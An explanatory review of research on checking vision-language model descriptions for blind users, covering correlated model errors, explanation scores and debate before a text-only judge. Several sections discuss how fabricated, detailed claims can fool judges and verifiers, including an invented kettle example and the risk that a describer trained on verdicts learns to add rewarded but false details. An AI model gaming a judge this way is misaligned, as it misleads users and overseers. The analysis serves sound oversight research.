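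Gemini's confident answers to unanswerable questions showed that a lack of hedging is a poor reason to prefer one model to another. A model can easily drop hedges and add details, so both cues favor a model that fabricates over an honest one describing the same blurred photograph.

### What disagreement can and cannot show

When participants had several descriptions, they almost stopped using these cues, although the descriptions still contained hedges and gaps. Inconsistency was the reason for 97 of 101 flags with the list and 112 of 118 with the summary. Inconsistency is a sounder basis for doubt because if one model says a bottle is square and another says it is round, at least one must be wrong, however confident both sound.

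When descriptions contradict each other, the user knows which claim to check, though not which description is wrong. One participant pointed out that he could settle the shape of the bottle by holding it, and would then trust the mistaken model less. Touch would give him independent evidence, and checking only the disputed claim takes much less effort than checking everything.

A detail that only one model mentions is harder to interpret. On the ancestry map, only some models gave a figure for Romania, and one participant flagged it as unreliable, but it was correct. The researchers had asked for ten numbers from a map with many more, so the models had picked different ones.

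If a map shows 40 numbers and three models each pick ten at random, a number that one model reports will be missing from both other descriptions 56% of the time, even if all three descriptions are accurate. If a fabricated number would be missing from both 90% of the time, then hearing a number from only one model multiplies the odds that it is false by just 1.6. A judge can get much better evidence by asking the other models about the same item, such as what the map shows for Romania, because their answers will agree with the first model's number or contradict it. The question should leave out the original number so that it doesn't suggest the answer.

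Details that appear in only one description can also be the most valuable. One participant, who often posts photographs online, learned from only one of the descriptions that the subject of a picture was out of focus. He said he would probably have missed this if he had used only ChatGPT.

The number of supporting descriptions can also mislead. In one of the researchers' examples, a television in a room has 33% support because all three Gemini descriptions mentioned it and the other six did not. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the nine descriptions provide at most three independent opinions.

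### When every model is wrong

One participant felt "pretty secure" about whatever appeared under agreements, because she thought a consensus of all the models deserved high confidence. How much confidence it deserves depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

Suppose three models each misread a value 20% of the time, and there are four equally likely wrong values. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The second and third models each have a one in four chance of picking the same wrong value as the first, so all three agree on a wrong value 0.05% of the time, or in one case in 2,000. If instead anything that misleads one model misleads the others in the same way, all three agree on a wrong value 20% of the time.

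The table also includes two intermediate cases. In these, some of each model's errors come from pictures that lead all three models to the same wrong value, and the rest are independent.

| Share of each model's errors common to all three | All three right | All three give the same wrong value | Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 53% | 2% | 4% |
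| Half | 63% | 10% | 14% |
| All | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Each model's accuracy is the same in every row. Even a small proportion of shared errors accounts for nearly all the cases in which the models agree on something false. As their errors become more alike, the models agree more often, but each agreement gives the judge weaker evidence that the description is true.

### How much vision-language models' errors overlap

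Real models fall well between the extremes. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) tested small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three companies whose models Chen and colleagues used. Each model answered about 17,000 questions on pictures three times, and the paper counted an error only when all three answers were wrong. In each pair of models, both were wrong on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the two models err equally often, each gets wrong about half of the questions that the other gets wrong. If their errors were independent and each had a 20% error rate, that share would be a fifth.

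Large collections of models are less varied than their size suggests. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families (groups with related designs and training) on three sets of questions. The correlation between models' results averaged 0.59 to 0.73 within families and 0.46 to 0.58 across them, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. By a standard statistical measure, the 17 models carried about as much information as 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the best single model was right but was outvoted, even when votes were weighted by accuracy.

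Adding more models leaves some errors in place. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading language models were all wrong at once on about 3% of the items in two sets of text questions, far more than the average correlation between pairs of models would predict.

Some of this overlap arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excessive agreement can fall almost to zero if researchers change what they count as independent. This matters for explaining why models fail together, but less to a blind person holding a blurred photograph, who needs to know how often that will happen.

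Models being wrong about the same image is also less dangerous if they give different wrong answers, because the judge then receives contradictory descriptions. Hou and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they made the same type of error 71% to 76% of the time, and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found a similar pattern in newer models. But two models that make the same type of error can still contradict each other, for example by miscounting the same objects and reporting different numbers.

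The best figures on how often models give the same wrong answer come from text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

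Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that turns a correlation into a rate of shared error. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.53, Bugaud's average across families on one set of questions. Both models are then wrong 12.5% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they agree on a false answer 7.5% of the time and on the true answer 72.5% of the time. Agreement then lowers the chance of error from 20% to about 9%. With independent errors and four equally likely wrong answers, it would lower it to 1.5%. This estimate is rough because it combines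 results from picture and text questions, but it suggests that a second opinion is useful, though much weaker than it seems.

### The same expected answer

Some pictures lead models towards one particular wrong answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird. They tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including the Claude model that Chen and colleagues used. All five recognized the original subjects and counted their features perfectly. On the altered pictures and the test's other tasks, they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers were the usual ones the researchers had predicted, such as three stripes.

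For such pictures, the assumption of four equally likely wrong values is much too optimistic, because most of the errors give the same wrong value. Checking for congruence doesn't help the judge either, since a false report of two legs fits what everyone knows about birds. These were leading models in early 2025, and pictures of three-legged birds are rare, but a product with a new recipe or a changed dose presents a similar problem.

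Models also tend to neglect the same evidence. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much six models' answers shifted. When blurring a picture had little effect on one model, it tended to have little effect on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. The part of each model that processes images usually registered the blur, but the answer rarely changed. In six examples, three models were all wrong with more than 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant detail made almost no difference. A judge who asked all three would find that they agreed confidently, even though their answers depended very little on the picture.

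### Choosing what to compare

Printed text is a more promising case. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, found that when 210 vision-language models read text in images, correct readings tended to match while wrong ones differed. A line of print usually has only one correct reading but can be garbled in many ways. The researchers then used the similarity between two readings to estimate the quality of text that models had extracted from 1,000 document pages. With each of three models as the checker, comparing readings matched human quality scores better overall than asking the checker to look at the page and grade the text. The improvement was moderate, from 36–40 to 48–51 on a 100-point measure that combines misses and false alarms.

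Comparing descriptions is useful to blind people, who have few other ways to check printed numbers. It should work best when blur or glare causes different models to misread a number in different ways. It helps less when a 6 looks like an 8, since all the models could make the same mistake.

Choosing a second model from another company may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues studied how often pairs of text models accept the same false claim, estimating each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because, in the formula, shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, so a different but inaccurate second model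 may add little protection.

A judge can also look for errors that the descriptions share, which comparing them would not reveal. Hou and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate from the picture and question alone whether a larger model would fail. Given one question that the larger model got wrong and one that it got right, the predictor rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time. It could help a user decide which answers to check first, but at the setting that best balanced misses and false alarms, only 25% to 43% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

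Asking opposite questions needs no extra training. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, even a judge who knows no arithmetic can tell that they share an error. After the researchers removed the models' bias towards "yes", the method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset and models.

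A blind user could try the same with a picture by asking whether the mug is to the left of the plate and, in a new chat, whether it is to the right. The new chat keeps the model from matching its earlier answer. Two models that both confuse left with right will still pass, because each model's two wrong answers are consistent.

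## Explanations that persuade people who cannot see the image

A judge who doubts an answer can also ask the model to explain it. The explanation gives the judge more claims to compare, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers checked difficult factual claims, half of them true. People with no evidence judged 59% of the claims correctly. People who read an explanation from ChatGPT, which gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims, judged 74% correctly. But on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, they judged only 35% correctly, compared with 49% for people with no evidence.

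The researchers also tried showing people arguments for and against the claim side by side. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation had been wrong. On the rest, it lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%, because ChatGPT could also argue convincingly for the wrong side. The single explanations were usually right, so people were less accurate overall with both arguments, at about 69%.

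Explanations can mislead even people who can see the picture. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave question-answering systems gray versions of color pictures and chose cases where this made them answer wrongly. Participants, who saw the pictures in color, rated the systems as slightly more competent when the wrong answers came with explanations. They even rated the systems' ability to recognize colors higher.

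In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a model's reasoning about a picture they could see. They reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contained a contradiction, 66% of those with a fabrication, 39% of those that left out an important step, and 16% of the sound ones. Confident wording made them less likely to notice errors. Without the picture, a reader could still find contradictions but would have little chance of spotting a plausible fabrication.

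*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied that harder case. In one experiment, people saw a question about a hidden picture and a model's answer, then judged the answer right or wrong or said they were unsure. They judged again after reading the model's explanation. In one group, "unsure" responses fell from 65% to 19%, but accuracy among those who gave a verdict fell from 67% to 63%. Out of 300 judgements, the number of wrong verdicts rose from 34 to 89. "Unsure" responses also fell sharply in the other eight groups, while accuracy rose in some and fell in others.

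### Two scores for an explanation

He and colleagues propose showing the judge a score for the explanation. They designed two, which measure different things.

Visual fidelity measures whether the explanation describes the picture accurately. GPT-4o first turns the visible details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions, worded so that "yes" confirms the detail. A vision-language model with access to the picture, called the verifier, then answers them. GPT-4o was also the verifier, except in tests of other verifiers.

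visual fidelity = questions answered "yes" ÷ all questions

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer and rules out the others. GPT-4o hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, so that repeating the answer earns no credit. It also turns each possible answer into a statement, and a text model then estimates the probability that the explanation implies each statement.

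contrastiveness = probability for the chosen answer ÷ sum of the probabilities for all the answers

This calculation doesn't use the picture, but it does need a list of possible answers.

In the researchers' main example, the model must say whether a photo shows morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. It answers "noon", but the photo shows the afternoon. Its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows suggesting that the sun is at its peak. The detail about the shadows is false, and the explanation's visual fidelity is 0.50.

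The explanation also never gives the time on the clock, which would have answered the question. The text model gives a probability of 0.98 that the explanation implies noon, 0.72 that it implies afternoon and 0.01 that it implies morning. Contrastiveness is therefore 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01), or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, a clear warning. An older measure, which checks only whether the explanation supports the chosen answer, gives 0.98.

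### How well the scores track correctness

The researchers took 500 questions from each of three collections. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions that require common knowledge as well as the picture, VizWiz has blind people's questions about their own photos, and MMMU-Pro has harder questions from many academic subjects. GPT-4o and two smaller models, LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, answered the questions. The table gives the average score for right answers minus the average score for wrong ones. This gap would be 0 if the score were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 if it separated them perfectly.

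| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| The two multiplied | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Older measure (text only) | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The product did best on two of the three collections. But visual fidelity alone beat the older text-only measure only on VizWiz, even when the verifier was given the picture.

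A judge also cannot treat visual fidelity as the probability that the answer is right. On MMMU-Pro, that estimate would be off by about 50 percentage points on average, probably because a model can describe a diagram accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

On VizWiz, GPT-4o's wrong answers got slightly higher product scores than its right ones. He and colleagues blame the answer key, which, for example, accepted "tall buildings" but not "downtown Toronto". They checked 20 GPT-4o answers that were marked wrong but had visual fidelity above 0.9, and found that 12 were valid. The answer key therefore explains part of the problem, but for LLaVA only three of 20 such answers were valid. The other 17 were wrong even though their explanations had passed the visual check.

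### What people did with the scores

In the main user study, participants saw a question, LLaVA's answer and its explanation, but not the picture. They were US crowd workers with university degrees. The researchers did not recruit blind people, so almost all the participants were presumably sighted. Ratings collected by Huh and colleagues suggested that blind people may be more easily misled.

Each participant judged ten answers, five right and five wrong, and could choose "unsure". Correct verdicts earned a bonus of ten cents and wrong ones reduced it by the same amount. Each version of the study had 30 participants. The published percentages for A-OKVQA correspond to these totals:

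| Shown with the explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 91 | 44 | 118 | 21 | 26 |
| A random score | 76 | 50 | 104 | 27 | 43 |
| The product score | 68 | 69 | 122 | 13 | 28 |

With the product score, accuracy among people who gave a verdict rose from 59% to 70%, and the miss rate fell from 61% to 45%.

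The random score contained no information, yet it cut the miss rate to 51%, about two-thirds of the improvement. It made people more suspicious, so false alarms and "unsure" responses also rose, and accuracy stayed at 60%. The product score reduced both misses and false alarms, but 36% of the answers people accepted were still wrong, compared with 44% when they saw no score.

People seem to have used the score as a general rating of trust. When the researchers labeled the product as visual fidelity, contrastiveness or the AI's confidence, accuracy varied by less than three points, a difference that could easily be chance with groups this small.

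Telling participants what the verifier had found helped more than giving them its score. Participants who saw visual fidelity as a percentage were 63% accurate and missed 59% of the wrong answers. Another group, who saw up to two details that the verifier had confirmed and up to two that it had not, were 69% accurate and missed 45% of the wrong answers. The same kind of list raised accuracy on VizWiz photos from 59% to 69%. A blind user holding the object could also check the unconfirmed details by touch.

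### Moving trust to the verifier

A judge who relies on visual fidelity has to trust the verifier instead of the describer. Experts checked 210 of the verification questions and found that GPT-4o had correctly answered about 95% of those it could settle from the picture. But overall accuracy doesn't show how many false details it confirmed. If 20 of 200 details are false, a verifier that confirms 10 of the false ones and makes no other mistakes is 95% accurate but misses half of the false details.

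The verifier's task in the user study was also easy, because GPT-4o was checking a much weaker model, LLaVA. On the full set of A-OKVQA questions, GPT-4o was right 91% of the time and LLaVA 70%. Even if LLaVA also got wrong every question that GPT-4o did, GPT-4o should get about 85% right on a set balanced like the one in the study. A judge who accepted LLaVA's answers only when GPT-4o gave the same answer would be right at least that often. Participants using the product score were right only 70% of the time, so anyone with such a verifier would do better to ask it the original question.

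A score would be more useful if the verifier were no better than the describer. But two leading models are more likely to make the same errors, so the verifier's approval would be weaker evidence that a description is accurate.

*PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a brain scan. Asked which side of the brain was abnormal, three of four leading models answered "right". The abnormality was on the right of the picture, but in such scans that is the patient's left. Asking again would produce the same answer, and a verifier that made the same mistake would confirm it. *PROVE* proposes, among other steps, asking a model to describe the relevant evidence without mentioning the original answer or the question's framing, then checking whether the description supports the answer. A neutral description would put the abnormality on the right of the picture, and a separate step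 could then convert that to the patient's left.

The most direct evidence on shared errors comes from models that check their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a new chat. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Each model then judged the wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

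Hiding a model's wrong first answer didn't solve the problem. When the model worked through the question again, it still gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time.

A narrower check worked better. The model answered again without access to its first answer, then identified a visible detail that would distinguish the two answers. A fresh copy of the model looked for that detail without being shown either answer, and the procedure kept the original answer only if the copy's observation supported it. This procedure accepted 40% of wrong answers, compared with 59% for the best of the other methods the researchers tried. But its success rates on right and wrong answers averaged only 61%, and guessing would average 50%. The models were small, and they had accepted fewer wrong answers on general pictures than on medical ones.

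He and colleagues' results are less clear. When GPT-4o checked its own explanations for A-OKVQA, the gap in visual fidelity between right and wrong answers was 0.09. When Qwen checked the same explanations, the gap was 0.16. GPT-4o may have been lenient towards its own errors, or Qwen may have been the better verifier, since it also separated its own right and wrong answers better than GPT-4o did.

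The wording of the verification questions could also bias the answers, because each question repeats a detail from the explanation and "yes" always counts in the explanation's favor. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), ten open models often accepted a false statement placed in their written reasoning over clear evidence in the picture, even on questions they almost always answered correctly without the false statement. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges given a picture often favored the more informative answer even when it conflicted with the picture. Adding questions about details known to be absent would show how often a verifier wrongly says "yes".

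### What contrastiveness can do without a verifier

Contrastiveness doesn't depend on how well a second model interprets the image, and on A-OKVQA it was the better of the two scores. When the researchers showed it to people as the AI's confidence, their accuracy was 69%, almost as high as with the product of the two scores. Under its own label, the same score gave only 64%, so the 69% may be partly luck. Still, much of the benefit on these questions may have come from the text alone, because a model that has missed the decisive detail may write a vague explanation that would suit several answers.

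But a blind person who asks what is in a bottle doesn't have four options to choose from. For VizWiz, GPT-4o wrote the alternatives after seeing the photo and the correct answer, and a real user's app would not have the correct answer. When the researchers replaced A-OKVQA's own options with alternatives written this way, the gap between right and wrong answers fell by about half.

Contrastiveness can also be low for a correct answer. One VizWiz user asked what color some pants were. LLaVA answered "pink" and explained that the man was wearing pink pajamas, an unusual choice for a casual setting. The explanation scored 1.00 on visual fidelity but only 0.07 on contrastiveness, probably because hiding the word "pink" removed the only evidence for the answer.

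The more serious weakness is that a fabrication can raise the score. If the explanation of the clock photo had falsely described both hands as pointing to twelve, it would have ruled out the afternoon and raised contrastiveness towards 1. He and colleagues suggest using their scores to train models to write better explanations, but training on contrastiveness alone would reward a model for supplying the decisive detail whether or not it was in the picture.

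## Two sighted models before a text-only judge

A fabricated detail can improve an explanation's score because nobody can dispute it. Debate adds an opponent that sees the same image. Adhikari and Lapata tested how much this helps a judge that cannot process images.

### From disagreement to verdict

Two models separately answer a question about a picture, such as whether a blue umbrella is under a black one in a photo of a boat. If their answers differ, the question goes into their disagreement set, and each model defends its answer before the text-only judge.

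Each model writes a general description of the picture for the judge. In the first round, it lists the visual details relevant to the question, including the position, color and size of objects, and argues from them. In the second, it reads both opening arguments, identifies where they disagree and rebuts the other model on those points. The judge reads the question, the two answers, the two descriptions and the arguments, then gives its own answer. On multiple-choice questions, it may pick an option that neither model defended.

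The researchers ran consultancies on the same disputed questions. In a consultancy, the judge reads one model's description, questions that model for two rounds and then decides.

The four debaters were small open models with about 7 billion parameters each (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns): Molmo-7B-O, Molmo-7B-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used 2,374 yes-or-no questions about perception and simple reasoning from MME, 847 multiple-choice college-level questions from MMMU, and 540 multiple-choice mathematical questions from MathVista.

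The models disagreed often, on 26% to 63% of a collection depending on the pair. The six possible pairs produced about 8,700 debates.

### How much the debates helped

The table covers only disputed questions. The first column shows how often the model's own answer was right. The next two show the judge's accuracy after consulting that model and after debates it took part in. The last shows how many points debate added to the model's own accuracy.

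| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | +28.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | +21.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | +5.5 |

Debate nearly doubled the figure for Molmo-O, but much of that gain requires no skill from the judge. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%, which is already better than a model that is wrong in most of its disputes. On multiple-choice questions both debaters can be wrong, so a coin toss does worse. Across all three collections, choosing between the debaters at random would score about 42%, the average of the first column.

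The judge's 59% is well above that, so the judge got useful information from the debates. Since at most one debater can be right, an average of 42% means one of them was right in about 84% of debates. If the judge never found a correct answer that both debaters had missed, it chose the right side in about 70% of those debates.

A stricter comparison is with the better debater. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on every collection, and a judge who always believed it would have been right in 55.0% of its disputes. Debate raised this by 5.5 points, but consulting Qwen2.5-VL alone raised it by 4.9. The 0.6-point difference could easily be chance, because with about 4,200 disputes each figure has a sampling error of roughly three-quarters of a point. Debate helps more when the judge doesn't know which model to consult, since consultancy averaged 53% across the four models, six points below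 debate.

Adhikari and Lapata report that both debate and consultancy made results worse when the two models were very unequal, as with pairs such as Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME. The reason is the gap in accuracy between the models. In the published results, Qwen2.5-VL was right on 82.9% of all MME questions and Molmo-O on 70.1%, a difference of about 304 questions. This difference must all come from the 670 questions they disputed, so Qwen2.5-VL was right on about 487 of these and Molmo-O on 183. A judge who ignored the arguments and always sided with Qwen2.5-VL would have been right on 73% of the disputed questions.

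The judge didn't know how accurate either model was, so it could not choose to trust the more accurate one. A blind person choosing between two apps often knows something about their track records. Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best cue for deciding whom to trust. If one app is much better than the other, listening to them argue may be worse than trusting the better one.

### Winning and being right

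A model wins when the judge adopts its answer. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL won far more often than it was right. In debate, win rates roughly matched accuracy, and more accurate models generally won more often. LLaVA-OneVision, however, won less often on the collections where it was more accurate.

Part of this contrast is built into the two methods. On a yes-or-no question, only one of two debaters can win and only one can be right, so their win rates add up to 100%, and so do their rates of being right. The judge therefore can't overtrust both, and even a judge who tossed a coin would show no overtrust of debaters on average. Two consultants are heard separately, so each can persuade the judge every time. The better evidence for debate is that accurate models won more often than inaccurate ones.

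A win rate that matches accuracy also doesn't show that the judge sided with whichever model was right. Suppose two models dispute 100 yes-or-no questions and each is right on 50. A judge who sided with the wrong model every time would still give each of them 50 wins.

Debate also gives the judge more to read. Each model wrote about as much per round in both conditions, so the judge read two descriptions and four arguments in a debate, but only one description and two arguments in a consultancy. Some of the benefit may come from comparing the two descriptions, as it did for the blind participants who read nine descriptions of one picture. Separating this effect from that of the arguments would require showing the judge both descriptions without any arguments.

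### What the judge's instructions reward

The judge used a detailed scoring sheet to list each debater's premises, meaning the observations offered as evidence, and score them from 1 to 3 on relevance, acceptability and credibility. It was to keep only premises that scored 3 on all three criteria. It then rated from 1 to 3 how consistent these were with the same debater's description of the picture, and chose an answer.

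Requiring premises to be relevant is reasonable, but a false premise can be as relevant as a true one. A premise counts as acceptable if it makes sense "based on common sense", which favors descriptions of what people expect to see. A debater who correctly reported that a bird in an altered picture had three legs would probably score lower than one who reported two.

Under the scoring sheet, credibility depends on how much detail a premise gives. Detail was a poor guide for blind people judging a single description, and AI judges have the same weakness. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o could see the picture and had to choose the better of two answers. It agreed with human raters 85% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. Without the picture, this bias was stronger in every model tested, by up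 to 18.6 points. A text-only judge is therefore likely to favor detail even without the scoring sheet.

Consistency is the most useful of the four criteria, because it can expose a debater who contradicts itself. In a sample judgement, the question was whether a picture contained fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. One debater argued that it did, but its description of the picture mentioned only clouds and sky. The judge marked it down for this but overlooked the plainer fault that the debater had counted two gray cars and only one minivan.

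The judge then gave the other debater full marks for credibility because the image "includes the tandem bicycle", although its only source for the bicycle was that debater. It also kept this debater's premises as though they had scored 3 on every criterion, although it had just given them 2 for acceptability. The instruction that debaters "can only include premises that they observe from the image" may have encouraged the judge to take observations as fact, but nothing in the procedure enforces that rule.

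An invented example shows how a coherent fabrication can win. Two models look at a dim photo of a kitchen and disagree about whether the kettle is plugged in. The kettle is unplugged. The first debater describes a steel kettle and a loose plug on the counter. The second describes the same kettle with a black cord running to a white double socket on the tiled wall, where a small red light is on. The photo shows no socket. When the first debater objects, the second replies that the toaster partly hides the socket and that the loose plug belongs to the toaster.

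| Criterion | Loose plug (true) | Cord in the socket (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3 | 3 |
| Acceptability | 3 | 3, since people often leave kettles plugged in |
| Credibility | 2, since it gives little detail | 3, since it gives colors, a position and a light |
| Consistency with own description | 3 | 3 |

The true premise fails the filter because its credibility score is too low, and the judge rules that the kettle is plugged in. The first debater said there was no socket, but the judge had only the two debaters' conflicting claims to go on. If the first debater had also admitted that the photo was too dim to be sure, it might have scored even lower.

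Better instructions can't fully solve this problem. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, consider a true account of a picture and a copy in which one visual detail is false. The false detail is as likely as the true one to anyone who has only the text, as when "green" replaces "blue" for a mug. A judge without the picture then has no reason to prefer either account, so

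chance of rating the true account higher = (1 − chance of a tie) ÷ 2

If the judge scores the two accounts equally 20% of the time, it favors the true one 40% of the time and the false one 40%. No scoring sheet can improve on this unless something in the text or the judge's knowledge distinguishes the true account from the false one.

The judge in the debates chose the right side much more often than that, so the debaters' false arguments must often have differed from true ones in ways it could use. Small models contradict themselves and reason badly. Debaters that made fewer of these mistakes would give a text-only judge fewer clues when they misperceived a picture.

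### Disputes that reasoning can settle

Two debaters can also agree on what is in a picture and disagree about what follows from it. One MME question is whether a picture shows Python code. The picture contains a line that prints "Hello, C++!". If both debaters quote the line and one concludes from those words that the code is C++, a judge who knows Python can correct the mistake without seeing the picture.

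Knowledge of that kind doesn't help when the models dispute what the picture shows. In a sample debate about a shaded map, the two Molmo models disagree about whether New Jersey has more hospital beds per million people than Georgia. In the first round, one says that Georgia is darker and the other says that New Jersey is. In the second round, they swap observations but keep their answers, so each now argues against its own answer. The judge can tell that both are unreliable, but it can't work out which state is darker by reasoning.

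The distinction matters because the judge was more than four times the size of the debaters and trained specifically to reason. Debate helped a lot on MMMU, where all four debaters had low accuracy and the questions require college-level knowledge. Some of this gain may come from the judge solving the problem itself. One MMMU question asks how many molecules of saccharin can be made from 30 carbon atoms, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulfur and 14 nitrogen. A judge that knows saccharin is C₇H₅NO₃S can answer without the picture or the debaters. There is enough carbon and oxygen for four molecules and more than enough of everything else, so the answer is four.

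The experiment did not test the judge with only the question and the possible answers, so it doesn't show how well the judge could do alone. Studies of text debates have used such controls. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) had judges answer without a debate, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with judging the answer alone.

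A similar control is easy to run with images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* gave GPT-6 Astra 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos removed, and its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. Without them, the model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four all three times, which suggests that most of its successes were lucky guesses. If a judge scored that low alone, its success in a debate would clearly be due to the debaters. On MME's yes-or-no questions, by contrast, guessing alone would score 50%.

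A text-only model can also benefit from a describer without debate. In *Be My Eyes* (2025), a research system that shares its name with the app, a strong text-only model questions a weaker vision-language model about a picture and asks for more detail when needed. The weaker model supplies the observations and the stronger one does the reasoning. The same division of labor could explain why the judge did almost as well after consulting Qwen2.5-VL as after hearing it debate. Testing judges of different sizes on the same transcripts would help show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

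### Errors the judge never hears about

The published figures for MME imply that both models gave the same wrong answer, and so had nothing to debate, on about 192 of the 2,374 questions. Qwen2.5-VL answered about 1,968 correctly and LLaVA-OneVision about 1,771, for a combined total of 3,739 correct answers. The models disagreed on 625 questions, and exactly one was right on each. Subtracting those 625 correct answers from the total leaves 3,114, or 1,557 questions that both got right. The models gave the same answer to 1,749 questions, so both were wrong on the remaining 192 or so.

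That is 11% of the questions on which they agreed, so a user who treated agreement as proof would accept a false answer that often. Even a judge who settled every dispute correctly would leave these errors in place, and the pair's overall accuracy would be 92%. That is still nine points better than Qwen2.5-VL alone, so debate could improve accuracy considerably.

The debaters were also sincere, in that each defended an answer it had already given. The instructions pushed them towards advocacy by telling each model to find support for "the answer assigned to you", but nobody had trained them to win. A describer trained on a judge's verdicts could learn to add the kind of detail the scoring sheet rewards, whether or not it was in the picture. The experiment doesn't show how the judge would handle such a describer.

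Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with hallucinated descriptions "can lead the judge to false conclusions". They suggest giving the judge partial access to the picture or finding better ways to tie arguments to visual evidence.

### Training models on the verdicts

The researchers also had the same 32-billion-parameter model turn each of the judge's verdicts into a short explanation of the answer. They trained each of four vision-language models on explanations from two of the collections and tested it on the third. The table gives overall accuracy across the three tests.

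| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancies | Trained on debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0% | 50.4% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0% | 75.2% | 77.2% |

Training on debates improved every model overall, although Qwen2-VL's MathVista score fell from 56.7% to 53.0%. For three of the four models, training on consultancies worked almost as well, even though the judge's verdicts were less accurate after consultancy. The models may therefore have learned partly from the style of the explanations or the format of the questions. In an earlier version of the study, Adhikari and Lapata noted that a model trained on a mixture of MME and MathVista tended to learn the yes-or-no format and neglect multiple choice.

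The instructions told the text-only model to write its explanations "as if you can see the image" and not to mention the debaters. This is worrying because if a debater invented a socket and won, the training example would present the socket as something directly observed. The tests measured whether the trained models' answers were right, so they don't show whether the models had become more likely to fabricate details.

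### Later work on debate

The closest successor is *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026), in which two models also defended their own answers before a judge that could not see the image. Ranaldi and Ranaldi extended the method to several languages and tested it on six tasks, where it consistently beat a single model. This supports the basic result, but a single model is the easier of the two baselines to beat. They also observe that ordinary debate provides little verifiable evidence for its verdicts, and they try to improve this by giving the arguments more structure.

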